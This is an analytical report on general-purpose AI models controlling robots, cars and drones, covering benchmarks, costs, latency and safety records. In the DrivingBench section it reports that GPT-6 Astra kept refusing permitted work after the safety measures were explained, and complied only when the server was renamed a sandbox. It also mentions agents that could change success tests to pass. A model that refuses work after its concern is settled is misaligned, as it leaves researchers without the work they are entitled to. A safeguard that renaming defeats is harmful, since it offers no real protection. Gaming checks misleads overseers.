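In Anthropic's July tests, Berman and colleagues had models write Python controllers and train policies for balancing a pendulum, making a one-legged robot hop, and keeping a ball in the air with pinball flippers. Nearly all the models did worse at training policies than at writing controllers. Training required them to choose the reward, network and training schedule together, with only 90 minutes per session. GPT-5.4 was the exception on the pinball task, where it was the only model that consistently trained a competent policy.

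The models had four hours to train policies for legged robots. GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview trained the best ones. The stronger models did reasonably well at getting the four-legged Go2 to stand up, but not the humanoid. The Go2 results were fragile. When the robot could start on its back, Claude Opus 4.6 never got it to stand.

Controllers for simple machines are easier for a general-purpose model to write. In *Sensory-Motor Control with Large Language Models via Iterative Policy Refinement*, Carvalho and Nolfi (2025) found that fairly small models could usually write near-optimal controllers for classic balancing problems by revising them after each test.

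Results with newer models are better. In Li and colleagues' ELEVATE system, Claude Opus 5.5 writes programs for a Go2 with an arm on its back. If a program keeps failing because the robot lacks a movement, such as leaning to reach further, the model trains a new controller for that movement in simulation. On the real robot, one of the resulting skills worked in 18 of 20 trials and another in 16 of 20.

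Training can also take place on real robots if they can practise unattended. In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, June 2026), coding agents first wrote software that checks whether an attempt succeeded and puts the objects back. After people corrected this software, the agents chose their own methods, ran the experiments and edited the training code.

All three agents wrote programs that could push a T-shaped block into place in simulation, but two of them failed on the real robot. When the agents could also train neural networks, they succeeded 99% of the time on several tasks, including putting pins into 4 mm holes. But that figure allows eight retries, so a controller that worked on only 40% of independent tries would also score 99%.

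Adding robots made the work faster but less efficient. Using eight robots instead of one cut the time for the pin task from more than 90 minutes to about 40, but total token use grew sharply. Xiao and colleagues found that agents in larger teams spent more time reading one another's results and less time running their robots.

### Producing training data

A model can also write a program whose only purpose is to produce demonstrations for a learned policy. The program can be slow or rely on information that only a simulator has, because it never controls the real robot. Tsui and colleagues suggest using FAEA's scripts this way.

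Li and colleagues report a test of the idea on a real two-armed robot. In PyRUA-DataFarm, a coding agent rebuilt each task in simulation after seeing one recording from the robot, and wrote a program that could do it. A video model then made the simulated runs look like camera footage. The researchers trained π0.5 on 100 such runs per task, and trained another copy on 100 demonstrations by human operators:

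| Test conditions | Trained on generated runs | Trained on human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 93 of 100 | 84 of 100 |
| New tablecloth and coloured light | 87 of 100 | 46 of 100 |

Generating the data cost $21 per task for setup and 80 cents per run, so 100 runs cost about $100, roughly the same as an operator's wages for 100 demonstrations. The main benefit was that the policy performed better when the surroundings changed.

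Generated simulations need checking because a policy will learn whatever they reward. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics*, an agent assigned to break the simulations found a real defect in about three-quarters of the 25 it examined. In PyRUA-DataFarm, one agent writes the test for success before another writes the program, so the second cannot change the test to make its program pass.

### What this changes about cost and speed

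The biggest saving is in setting up the robot and writing the first version of its software. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) split eight staff members who were not robotics experts into two teams and asked them to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. One team could use Claude, and it finished its tasks in about half the time. In June 2026, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, gave most of the same programming work to Claude Opus 4.7 alone:

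| | Time for the four tasks both teams completed | Code written for the project |
|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes | 1,136 lines |
| Team with Claude Opus 4.1 | 181 minutes | 10,309 lines |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 1,045 lines |

Opus 4.7 was therefore about 20 times faster than the faster team, which already had an AI model's help. The tasks were mostly about software, such as connecting to the camera and the laser scanner. Opus 4.7 got the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the start, but without enough control to bring it back. Ilie and colleagues note that the robot came with its own walking controller, so the experiment did not test whether Claude could develop one.

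The new building cost can be roughly estimated from the charger program. The agent produced 1.09 million output tokens, which would cost $44 at Claude Fable 5.2's price. An engineer who stayed for all 2.6 hours would cost $260. The total is a little over $300 plus the charge for input tokens, compared with $144,000 for a traditional pipeline. By the earlier break-even formula, a $300 program pays for itself after about 54 successes if the alternative is a general-purpose model that costs $5.60 per success. This estimate is optimistic because it uses the fastest of the six conditions.

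Other jobs take far longer. In PyRUA-REAL, another project that Li and colleagues describe, agents developed programs on two real robot arms. They first succeeded at storing blocks after about 1.5 hours and at pushing a T-shaped block after about 45 hours. After 240 hours, they still had no program that could insert an Ethernet plug by itself.

Once a program is finished, the model's latency no longer matters. In a system called RAX, a coding agent needed 17 minutes to generate the movements for its first success at one RoboDojo task, but its finished program needed about six seconds per attempt. Agents that can choose between steering directly and using a program take latency into account. In Li and colleagues' *Embodied First Exam* (2026), a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, agents steered the robot directly in 61% of sampled attempts when the simulator waited for them, but used a program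 in 97% when it kept running.

### Why testing becomes the larger cost

A program that succeeded in 30 of 30 trials could still have a true success rate as low as about 90%. Establishing 99% reliability would take 300 attempts without a failure. At 1 to 2.3 minutes each, these would take 5 to 11.5 hours and cost $150 to $350 in operators' wages, about as much as writing the program. The eight programs had an average success rate of 92.1%, so most would probably fail this test. Much of the engineering time in a traditional pipeline goes into raising the success rate from about that level to 99%.

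Chen and colleagues estimate that their study used $70,000 of computing, mostly to run programs in simulation, and $36,500 in model fees to write and revise those programs.

Automatic tests can also be wrong, and a controller that has learned to pass a faulty test will look better than it is. An audit of seven simulation benchmarks, cited by Li and colleagues, found one that counted a bottle knocked off the table as placed in a bin. Vision-language models are also unreliable at telling success from failure. The best of 13 tested in one benchmark had a balanced accuracy of only 77%.

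Developing a controller on a real robot risks physical damage. Bercik left Claude Fable 5.1 working on a hobby arm overnight, and by morning the arm had moved three blocks into the marked area. Earlier, it had pressed its gripper against the table almost hard enough to tear itself from its clamps. Claude corrected the software afterwards, but a stronger arm could have done damage the first time.

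### When to call the model back

A finished program can handle any failure its author anticipated, such as a slipped cup if the code includes a step for picking it up again. The model is needed again when the code has no suitable step, for example because the cup has rolled under the shelf or the owner has bought mugs with a different handle. The pipeline Astra wrote for Toloka had this problem with clamps. More practice before the program is finished does not always help. Doubling RAX's practice from four episodes to eight raised its success at plugging in a charger from 26% to 94%, but its score for hanging mugs stayed between 33% and 39% however much it practised.

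A new camera, gripper or table height can also invalidate a program, because the code may contain measurements that depend on them. The team should then have the model revise the program and repeat the tests, including those it passed before.

The robot also needs a way to notice that it is failing. One method, Code-as-Monitor, has a vision-language model write a short checking program before each step. The program runs continuously, and the robot calls the model again only when something moves out of place. In a simulated block-stacking task where the robot often dropped blocks, the method succeeded 88% of the time and took 25 seconds, compared with 77% and 34 seconds for a system that repeatedly queried a model. It works less well for failures that involve force but no visible movement, such as a plug jammed in its socket.

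False alarms can cancel out the benefit of a failure detector. According to calculations in a study of detectors for VLAs, even one that caught every failure instantly would do more harm than good if its false alarm rate exceeded 2% to 3%, because of the unnecessary interruptions. A real detector with a rate of about 7% gave worse results than having none.

Even occasional calls to the model can also make up most of the running cost. If a program costs a tenth of a cent per attempt and one attempt in 20 needs $5 of help from a model, the average cost rises to about 25 cents. That is still far below $5, but it falls further only if the model fixes the program each time instead of just helping the robot through that attempt. The robot must also be able to wait safely for the model's answer.

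## Is the answer different for cars and drones?

The answer is different for cars. On a public road, a controller has a fraction of a second to respond, and its developer has to show over millions of miles that it is safe. General-purpose models are far from meeting either requirement. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra finished a short course in a car park at about 1.5 km an hour. Specialised systems already carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, although some developers now use general-purpose models to train parts of them. Drones are more like robot arms. A general-purpose model can write much of the software that steers a drone, while the drone's own flight controller keeps it in the air.

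### What changes on the road

A robot arm can stand still while it waits for an answer, but a car at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) covers 3 metres in 0.1 seconds and 90 metres in 3 seconds. Braking then takes another 64 metres if the car slows by 7 metres a second every second, a reasonable assumption for a dry road.

| Latency | Distance before braking starts | Total stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
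| 0.1 seconds | 3 m | 67 m |
| 3 seconds | 90 m | 154 m |
| 13 seconds (Astra's average time between commands in the car park) | 390 m | 454 m |

If a stationary lorry comes into view 100 metres ahead, the car stops with 33 metres to spare when the latency is 0.1 seconds. With a latency of 3 seconds, it has only 10 metres left for braking and hits the lorry at about 28 metres a second.

Other people also move while the controller computes. In 3 seconds, a pedestrian can walk about 4 metres, more than the width of a lane.

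A driving system needs a much longer safety record than a robot arm. Road crashes in the United States kill roughly 1.2 people per 100 million miles driven. To be 95% confident that its system does no worse, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death. Showing with the same confidence that an arm is 99% reliable takes about 300 attempts without a failure.

A car also has to keep driving safely when it loses its connection, for example in a tunnel. Zeyu Shen, a Princeton doctoral student, told Williams that Astra is far too large to run on board. A car steered by Astra would therefore need a local backup that can drive competently, at least until the car could pull over.

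### From separate stages to large driving models

Early driving systems were specialised pipelines. According to *DriveAction* (2025), engineers built and tuned separate parts for perception, prediction, planning and control. When the car approached a cyclist, the perception part located the bicycle, the prediction part estimated its path, the planning part chose a route around it, and the control part turned the wheel. Each part received only what the previous one passed on. If the perception part passed on only the bicycle's position and speed, the planning part could not take into account that the cyclist was looking over one shoulder, about to turn.

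According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the self-driving industry once used separate modules for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights, but these became impossible to maintain at scale. The robotaxi company has since moved to fewer, larger models.

End-to-end systems replace the stages with a single network that turns sensor readings into a driving decision. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) describes one that proposes several paths, scores each for qualities such as safety and comfort, and picks the best. Most of the computing in such systems goes into processing camera images. A typical image network produces thousands of tokens per frame, and the planner must process them for hundreds of possible paths. Kirby and colleagues reduce this work by compressing each camera's view into a small, fixed number of tokens.

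Tesla and the British company Wayve are the best-known developers of end-to-end driving, which needs a lot of data. According to *刚刚，GPT-6开真车考过了科目二！* from the financial news site 华尔街见闻, Tesla has data from 12 billion miles of driving.

Waymo takes a middle route. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model with two parts that feed a shared decoder. The fast part combines camera, lidar (laser scanning) and radar data. The slower part, a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini and fine-tuned on Waymo's driving data, interprets unusual scenes. The decoder predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. Engineers can train the whole model at once, as in an end-to-end system, but it also outputs a list of objects and a map of the road that other software can check.

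This model is too big to run in the car, so Waymo adapts it for driving and distils the result into a smaller model that runs on board. Separate software in the car checks every path the smaller model proposes against traffic laws and physical limits, and blocks any that would break a limit or risk a collision.

Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, used this check to argue against relying on a single end-to-end system. He told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that even the best models "with trillions of parameters still hallucinate". Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, because its lead would shrink if rivals could match its safety with data and one big network. But an independent check is sensible whichever network proposes the path.

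NVIDIA sells chips to carmakers and publishes driving models they can adapt, including the Alpamayo VLAs. The largest, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 32 billion parameters, according to Mozaffari (2026), in *Robotics*. 钛媒体's *英伟达发布Alpamayo 2 Super自动驾驶模型，开放商业授权助推Robotaxi规模化部署* reported that NVIDIA opened it to commercial use on August 4. The model can produce a path for the car with written reasons for that path, and can label training data for other models.

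The in-car version, Alpamayo 2 Edge, has 2 billion parameters. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) reports that it takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to go from camera image to planned path on NVIDIA's in-car computer, DRIVE AGX Thor. A car moving at 30 metres a second travels about 5 metres in that time. Writing out its reasoning takes the model longer, so it does this only when a scene requires it. Training in a simulator that responded to its driving improved its score by 48.9%.

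A much smaller specialised model can still compete. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), from the research group KE:SAI, describes a policy with 68 million parameters that outperformed two earlier NVIDIA models, Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, in the AlpaSim simulator. KE:SAI trained it on about 1,800 hours of public driving data, compared with 80,000 hours for Alpamayo 1. Training took less than a day on eight data-centre chips, which would cost under $580 at $3 per chip-hour. Paying drivers $30 an hour to record the data would cost $54,000, compared with $2.4 million for Alpamayo 1's data.

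KE:SAI attributes much of the difficulty of training such policies to shortcuts. In ordinary traffic, a car's current speed is a good guide to its speed a second later, so a policy can score well in training by keeping its speed constant. On the road, it brakes too late when the car in front slows down. A policy can also steer straight for the points that mark its route, even when one lies off the road. KE:SAI's policy therefore first learned to interpret the scene without being given its speed or route. The researchers added the speed in a second stage and the route points in a third, which omitted the points from 75% of the examples.

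The scoring method also affects which driving model looks best. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) explains that early tests measured how far a planned path was from a human driver's. By that measure, a car that stays in its lane at a different speed can score worse than one that swerves off the road. AlpaSim instead lets the policy drive and feeds the consequences back to it. Winning in AlpaSim is stronger evidence than closely matching a human's path, but the comparison did not include the Alpamayo 2 models.

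### What the computer costs the car

Small models matter because the car has to carry and power its computer. In *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, a talk on Waymo's research, Vanhoucke reported that performance improves with model size, data and the amount of computing used while driving. Developers therefore have a reason to install bigger computers.

Prices and power use vary between cars, so this example uses assumed figures. Suppose an electric car has two computers in case one fails, and together they cost $7,000 and draw 500 watts.

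| | Town, averaging 25 km/h | Motorway, 108 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Energy to move the car 100 km | 15 kWh | 20 kWh |
| Energy for the computers over 100 km | 2 kWh | 0.5 kWh |
| Increase | 13% | 2% |

The computers use far more energy per kilometre in town because the car takes longer to cover each kilometre. They cut the in-town range of a car with a 60 kWh battery from 400 km to about 353 km, and doubling their power draw would cut it to 316 km. Their electricity costs only about 30 cents per 100 km in town, so the main drawbacks are the lost range and the extra charging time.

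The purchase price matters more for a private car than for a robotaxi. A $7,000 price works out at less than 2 cents per kilometre for a taxi that covers 400,000 km, but nearly 5 cents for a private car that covers 150,000 km in its life. The private buyer also pays the whole $7,000 at the start. Lidar and radar add to the price.

### General-purpose models at the wheel

In the best-known test of a general-purpose model driving a real car, the car moved much more slowly than ordinary traffic. *DrivingBench*, by Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, gave four models control of a Toyota Corolla on a course marked with cones. 华尔街见闻 reported that the course was about 130 metres long and 8 metres wide, shaped like an upside-down U, and ended in a parking bay, and that a $999 device running openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, operated the steering, accelerator and brakes.

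The model received two camera views, the car's speed and the steering angle. It output either a direction, a speed and a duration in seconds, or a command to stop. The model ran in the cloud, and the car connected to it through a phone's internet connection. The car kept following the last command while the model computed the next. The researchers capped the speed at 3.5 metres a second, and one of them sat in the driver's seat with a foot over the brake.

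Each model had up to three attempts in one conversation, so it could learn from its failures. The score measures how far the car got along the course while staying within 4 metres of the centre line.

| Model | First attempt | Best attempt | Model cost, all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 100% (second attempt) | $9.75 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9% | 45% (third attempt) | $3.95 |
| Grok 4.6 | 8% | 11% (second attempt) | $0.66 |
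| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | $1.05 |

Astra finished in 5 minutes 22 seconds with 24 commands, about one every 13 seconds. Its average speed was 0.42 metres a second, roughly a third of walking pace. *GPT-6 is a Better Driver than Grok & Claude* (Walford, 2026) described the car as moving in "short, deliberate lurches". The run cost $7.74, or about $86 per hour of driving, which is more than a human driver would charge.

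Astra finished once in two attempts, which is too few to estimate a success rate, and by the second attempt it had already seen half the course. The result still shows that a model with no driving training can understand a marked lane and steer a real car along it. The gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, which never got beyond 6%, is too wide to be luck alone. According to 华尔街见闻, the other three models failed because they misread the cones.

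Astra also refused at first to send commands to a real car. It had told the researchers it was ready, and it kept refusing after they explained the safety measures. It agreed after they renamed the server connecting it to the car "DrivingBench Sandbox". Such refusals make a controller impractical, and they offer little protection against misuse if renaming a server can overcome them.

### Drones

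A four-rotor drone has to adjust its motors constantly to stay level, but off-the-shelf drones come with a flight controller that does this. The remaining problem is deciding where to fly, and a general-purpose model can write software for that in advance.

Anthropic's *Project Pilot* reports results from Drone-Bench, a benchmark that the company Andon Labs created in consultation with Anthropic. The overall goal is to find and follow a particular person in an office, which requires five pieces of software:

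| Task | What the software has to do |
|---|---|
| Reconstruct | Turn videos of the office into a 3D model and a flat map of obstacles |
| Localise | Work out where the drone is on the map from its camera view |
| Navigate | Plan a route between rooms and fly it, correcting for drift |
| Detect | Find the person in the video feed, using a photo of their face |
| Follow | Keep the person in view and at a steady distance |

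Andon Labs tested 15 models in simulation, from GPT-4o to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The target for each task was the performance of software that Andon's staff wrote with help from coding agents. The staff were AI experts rather than full-time roboticists, so the target is well below what a specialist drone company could achieve.

Fable 5 did best. Its best run matched or beat the target on every task except reconstruction, where the top models reached only about 47% of the target. It reached the target on three of the five tasks when averaged over ten runs. Anthropic found that models' average performance was about six months behind their best runs.

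The drone completes the job only if every piece works. If each of five pieces worked 80% of the time independently, it would succeed only 33% of the time. On a real drone, Fable 5's software followed a person more closely than Andon's did. But errors in its map of the office carried over into the steps that relied on it, and the drone flew at a wall that the software had mistaken for a doorway. The tests used slow flight in one office with few people, so they are weak evidence about flying outdoors or in a crowd.

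Models can also work on the lower levels of a drone's software. *DroneBench*, a separate benchmark by the aerospace engineer Holder, found that Claude Opus 4.6 could write a controller for a drone's full movement and rotation, and fine-tune a VLA without help.

Running a large model on board is harder in a drone than in a car. Suppose a small drone has a 50 watt-hour battery and uses 150 watts to hover, which gives it 20 minutes in the air. A 25-watt computer would cut that to about 17 minutes, and the computer's weight would reduce it further. A drone that runs the model in the cloud avoids this loss of flight time, but needs a safe way to land when the connection drops.

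### Waymo's safety record

Waymo has far more evidence for its specialised system than anyone has for a general-purpose model. In September 2026, the company analysed 271 million driverless miles, up to June, and found 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). At the reported 82% reduction, that works out to about 185 such crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, reported that the difference was larger for pedestrians and cyclists.

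The numbers are too large for chance to explain the difference. The estimate for human drivers is weaker, because Waymo had to choose which drivers and roads to compare its cars with. An independent study from July reached a similar conclusion with less data. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reported 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's own analysis implies only about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, so the two studies must count different kinds of crash. By comparison, Astra's entire record in DrivingBench covers 202 metres.

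A self-driving system can perform well on average and still be weak on one kind of road. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after some of them drove through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department called the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". A widely shared video also showed a Waymo car trying to pass a police vehicle that was holding back traffic.

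The order applied only to California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere. This was the second time in 2026 that Waymo had halted them in California over safety problems. It had offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company can still test on California's freeways with trained specialists on board (EconoTimes, 2026, *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction*).

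### Would broader knowledge help in rare cases?

The case for general knowledge is strongest for scenes that driving data rarely contains. In one of Waymo's two examples, a burning vehicle leaves the lane beside it physically clear. A system that looks only for free space would drive past, while a model that recognises fire can suggest turning round. In the other, a police officer is directing traffic with hand signals, which are hard to follow without knowing what they mean. In both cases, Waymo's vision-language model passes a hint to the faster part of the system. Waymo says such models are too slow to control the car and do not judge space well enough to drive alone.

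Those examples show how the knowledge could help, but Waymo does not report how often it does. Its cars drove into closed lanes almost a year after the company described this component, so including it does not reliably prevent such mistakes. The vision-language model may have missed the closures, or the rest of the system may have given its output too little weight.

The problem may not have been a lack of knowledge, since roadworks are common and any system trained on millions of miles of driving will have seen plenty of cones. A closure is difficult partly because it contradicts the car's stored map, and partly because a row of cones can be ambiguous from a distance. Three of the four general-purpose models in DrivingBench also had trouble with cones, at walking pace or below.

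Older tests also found that general knowledge can mislead models. *DriveBench* (2025) tested 12 vision-language models on driving questions and found that they often gave plausible answers without relying on the image, especially when it was degraded or missing. A model that predicts an open lane because lanes are usually open could make the same mistake as a car that relies on its map. *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test* (2025) found that models frequently struggled with questions about who has right of way. The models in these tests are much older than Astra, so the results show a type of error to look for, not how often current models make it.

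The time available also limits how a general-purpose model could help. If the cones for a lane closure become visible 250 metres ahead, a car at 30 metres a second reaches them in about eight seconds. An onboard vision-language model that answers in two or three seconds could warn the car in time to change lanes. Astra takes 13 seconds per command, so it would answer after the car had entered the closure. It could still help the cars behind if the first car sent its images to the cloud and the rest of the fleet received the warning.

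General-purpose models can help train and test a driving system before the car sets off, when they don't have to answer in a fraction of a second. Waymo (2026) introduced a generative model that creates realistic simulated scenes, such as a vehicle driving the wrong way, so that the driving system can practise events that are too rare or dangerous to stage. Waymo also uses a separate AI "critic" to search its driving records for mistakes. A model with general knowledge of roadworks could generate hundreds of unusual closures for practice and check whether the car handled each one.

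The most direct test would be to run one driving system through the same rare scenes with and without its general-knowledge component, in a simulator where other traffic reacts. Waymo has such a simulator and records of its own failures, so it could run this comparison on the closures its cars entered.

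## How would cheaper models and faster chips change the choice?

Falling prices could make general-purpose models the cheaper choice for many more small or changing jobs within a year or two. On a busy factory line, however, under the earlier assumptions, a specialised controller would pay for itself in about a year of work even if the general-purpose model were free and just as fast, because the specialised controller fails less often. Response times and on-board computers are also improving, but they have much further to go. Cheaper models also make specialised controllers cheaper to build, which offsets part of the change.

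### How fast prices fall

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest way to reach each score on five benchmarks of maths, science and games such as chess. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

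How fast prices fall depends on the subject and on how long models have had the ability. Prices fell by a factor of 16 to 19 a year for maths but only 7 to 10 for games. They fell fastest just after a model first reached a score, by a factor of 75 a year, and two years later this had slowed to 4.7. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that prices fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

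Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline in the posted prices of 3,208 models. After adjusting for quality, prices roughly halved each year. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell.

These rates lead to very different prices for a robot attempt that costs $5 today, which is about what Toloka paid for an episode with GPT-6 Astra:

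| Assumed fall in price | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 13 times a year (Roodman and Bye's average) | 38 cents | 3 cents |
| 7 times a year (their low figure for games) | 71 cents | 10 cents |
| About 2 times a year (Zhu, adjusted for quality) | $2.41 | $1.16 |
| None (Zhu, per completed task) | $5 | $5 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Roodman and Bye tracked the fall in the lowest price at which newer models can match an older result. Someone who needs Astra only to sort the recycling, and finds that it can, could see a similar fall in price, but a buyer who always chooses the newest model will not. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Astra cost 2.5 times as much per token at launch as GPT-5.6 Sol did at the time. GPT-6.2 Astra, released 11 weeks later, is only 20% cheaper than GPT-6 Astra.

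It is also uncertain whether robot tasks will follow the trend, because none of the five benchmarks involves a robot, and the cost of a robot task depends on the harness as well as the model. The trend also does not lower the operator's wages. Supervising one of Robocurve's 2.5-minute attempts costs $1.25 and the tokens cost 94 cents, so making tokens 13 times cheaper would reduce the total only from $2.19 to $1.32.

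### Can a cheaper model already replace Astra?

In one recent case, the cost of an ability fell very quickly. On September 29, less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI's smaller GPT-6.1 Sol came within one point of Astra's score on a broad index of reasoning, knowledge and office tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.72 per task and Astra cost $3.26, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). In November, GPT-6.2 Sol matched Astra's score at about 15% of the cost per task (Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026)). If the cost of controlling robots had fallen by the same proportion, the $5 attempt would already cost 75 cents.

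The robot results are mixed. In Artificial Analysis' test with physical arms, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 78 and GPT-6.2 Astra 79, but the company says the leading models can now do most of the test's basic tasks, so the test may be too easy to show a difference between the two. On the harder simulated humanoid test, Astra led by 17 points. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes an October simulation comparison in which GPT-6.1 Sol was the best value of four general-purpose models, but its score dropped more than twice as much as Astra's when the testers added noise to the camera images or partly covered the lens. A cheap model may therefore be good enough for easy tasks with clean images, but a dusty workshop could need the expensive one.

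Changing the harness can save as much money as a year of falling prices. 数码选购课 (2026), in *单任务要花36美元成本，OpenAI这机器人路线能走通吗？*, reported results from NVIDIA's Astranomy study, which ran Astra on RoboLab-120 in two ways. As a full coding agent, Astra succeeded 74.8% of the time at $36.40 per success. When it output movements directly, with no history between calls, it succeeded 66.3% of the time at $1.96 per success. With the same model in the same month, the second setup was nearly 19 times cheaper per success, and its success rate was 8.5 percentage points lower.

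The agent used about 190 times as many tokens as the direct version but paid much less per token, probably because most of its tokens were cached history. GPT-6.2 Astra's cached input costs 60% less than GPT-6 Astra's, so the new prices should cut the agent's bill by far more than the headline 20%.

### Failing less often

Cost per success also falls when a model fails less often, even if its prices stay the same. On the hardest tasks of RoboDojo-RC, where the leading model finishes about one in ten at $115 per success, Playground projected two paths for the next year:

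| | Tasks finished | Time per success | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | About 1 in 10 | About 30 minutes | $115 |
| A year later, at the pace of the past two years | About 1 in 4 | About 12 minutes | About $46 |
| A year later, at the pace since September | About 9 in 10 | About 3 minutes | About $12 |

The faster path is based on less than three months of data. Playground measures progress by the odds that the best controller outscores π0 on the same benchmark. Those odds doubled about every five months for two years, then about every five weeks from September. But a roughly fivefold rise in the odds came from two models released within eight days of each other, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Playground also sells robot evaluations, so it benefits from interest in the subject.

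Playground believes that AI companies have begun to fine-tune their general-purpose models for robots. Its evidence is indirect. Across 21 language models, robot skill mostly tracks coding skill, but GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 do far better with robots than their coding scores predict. If Playground is right, some of the recent jump in robot skill could be a one-off gain from starting that training, and "general-purpose" would be a less exact description of these models.

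The savings from fewer failures and lower prices will not simply multiply, because a model that finishes nine in ten of these tasks in late 2027 would probably be new and expensive. If the price of that level of ability then fell to one-thirteenth, a success would cost about $1 in late 2028.

### How much faster can answers get?

Balancing a legged robot at the joints requires 83 answers a second. Language models produced 0.3 a second in July, so their speed would have to double about eight times. GPT-6.2 Astra, which takes about ten seconds per decision, would need almost ten doublings.

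Published response times for general-purpose models controlling robots go back only a few months and come from different tasks, so they do not support a trend like the one for prices. The table instead assumes two rates of improvement:

| Goal | Time per answer | Doublings of speed from 10 seconds | Years, if speed doubles every year | Years, if it doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
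| Steer an arm with one-second action chunks | 1 second | 3.3 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Match a quick VLA | 0.1 seconds | 6.6 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| Balance a legged robot at the joints | 0.012 seconds | 9.7 | 9.7 | 4.8 |

The first goal matters most for the choice of controller, because an arm that gets a new plan every second can move almost continuously.

Some of the improvement can come without faster chips. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that both models do better on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, which reduces delay and cost. There is probably more to gain by shortening the models' thinking on simple tasks. *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (徐, 2026) quotes the Tsinghua University researcher Xu Huazhe, who found that Astra's thinking time is about the same for simple and complex tasks. A version that thought only briefly before simple steps, such as moving an empty gripper, would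 be much faster on average.

Small models are already much quicker. Before GPT-6 came out, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* listed a model that produces 939 tokens a second, enough to write a 500-token answer in about half a second. A cloud service can therefore deliver text at that speed, although these models do not steer robots well. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the shortest delay before an answer began, at 0.35 seconds. With that delay, even a one-word answer would take about 30 times longer than balancing allows.

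Better chips cannot remove network delay. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so a signal takes at least 10 milliseconds to reach a data centre 1,000 km away and return. A robot that balances by controlling its joints has only 12 milliseconds for each command. Even if the model computed instantly, it would need to run on the robot or nearby.

The robot's own movement also takes time. In the earlier example of a task with ten seconds of movement and ten model calls, the total time falls quickly at first and then hardly at all:

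| Time per answer | Total time |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 110 seconds |
| 1 second | 20 seconds |
| 0.1 seconds | 11 seconds |

For a robot arm in a still scene, cutting the response time to one second gives nearly all the benefit. Responding faster than that matters when something in the scene moves.

### When will a larger model fit on the robot?

On-board computers improve much more slowly than cloud prices fall. NVIDIA's specifications for two generations of its robot computer show the pace:

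| | Jetson AGX Orin (2022) | Jetson AGX Thor (2025) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised operations per second | 275 trillion (8-bit) | 2,070 trillion (4-bit) | 7.5 times |
| Memory | 64 GB | 128 GB | 2 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 205 GB a second | 273 GB a second | 1.3 times |
| Maximum power | 60 watts | 130 watts | 2.2 times |
| Launch price of the developer kit | $1,999 | $3,499 | 1.75 times |

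The first row overstates the gain because it compares performance at different levels of precision. At 8 bits, Thor performs about 1,035 trillion operations a second, 3.8 times as many as Orin. Performance per dollar therefore a little more than doubled in three years, a gain of about 30% a year.

Memory bandwidth matters more for a model that writes its answer one token at a time. The chip has to read the model's weights from memory for every token, which sets an upper limit:

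tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

For models that use all their parameters for every token, stored at 4 bits each, Thor's limits are:

| Parameters | Memory needed | Most tokens per second | Shortest time for 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 1.5 GB | 182 | 2.7 seconds |
| 7 billion | 3.5 GB | 78 | 6.4 seconds |
| 30 billion | 15 GB | 18 | 27 seconds |
| 200 billion | 100 GB | 2.7 | About 3 minutes |

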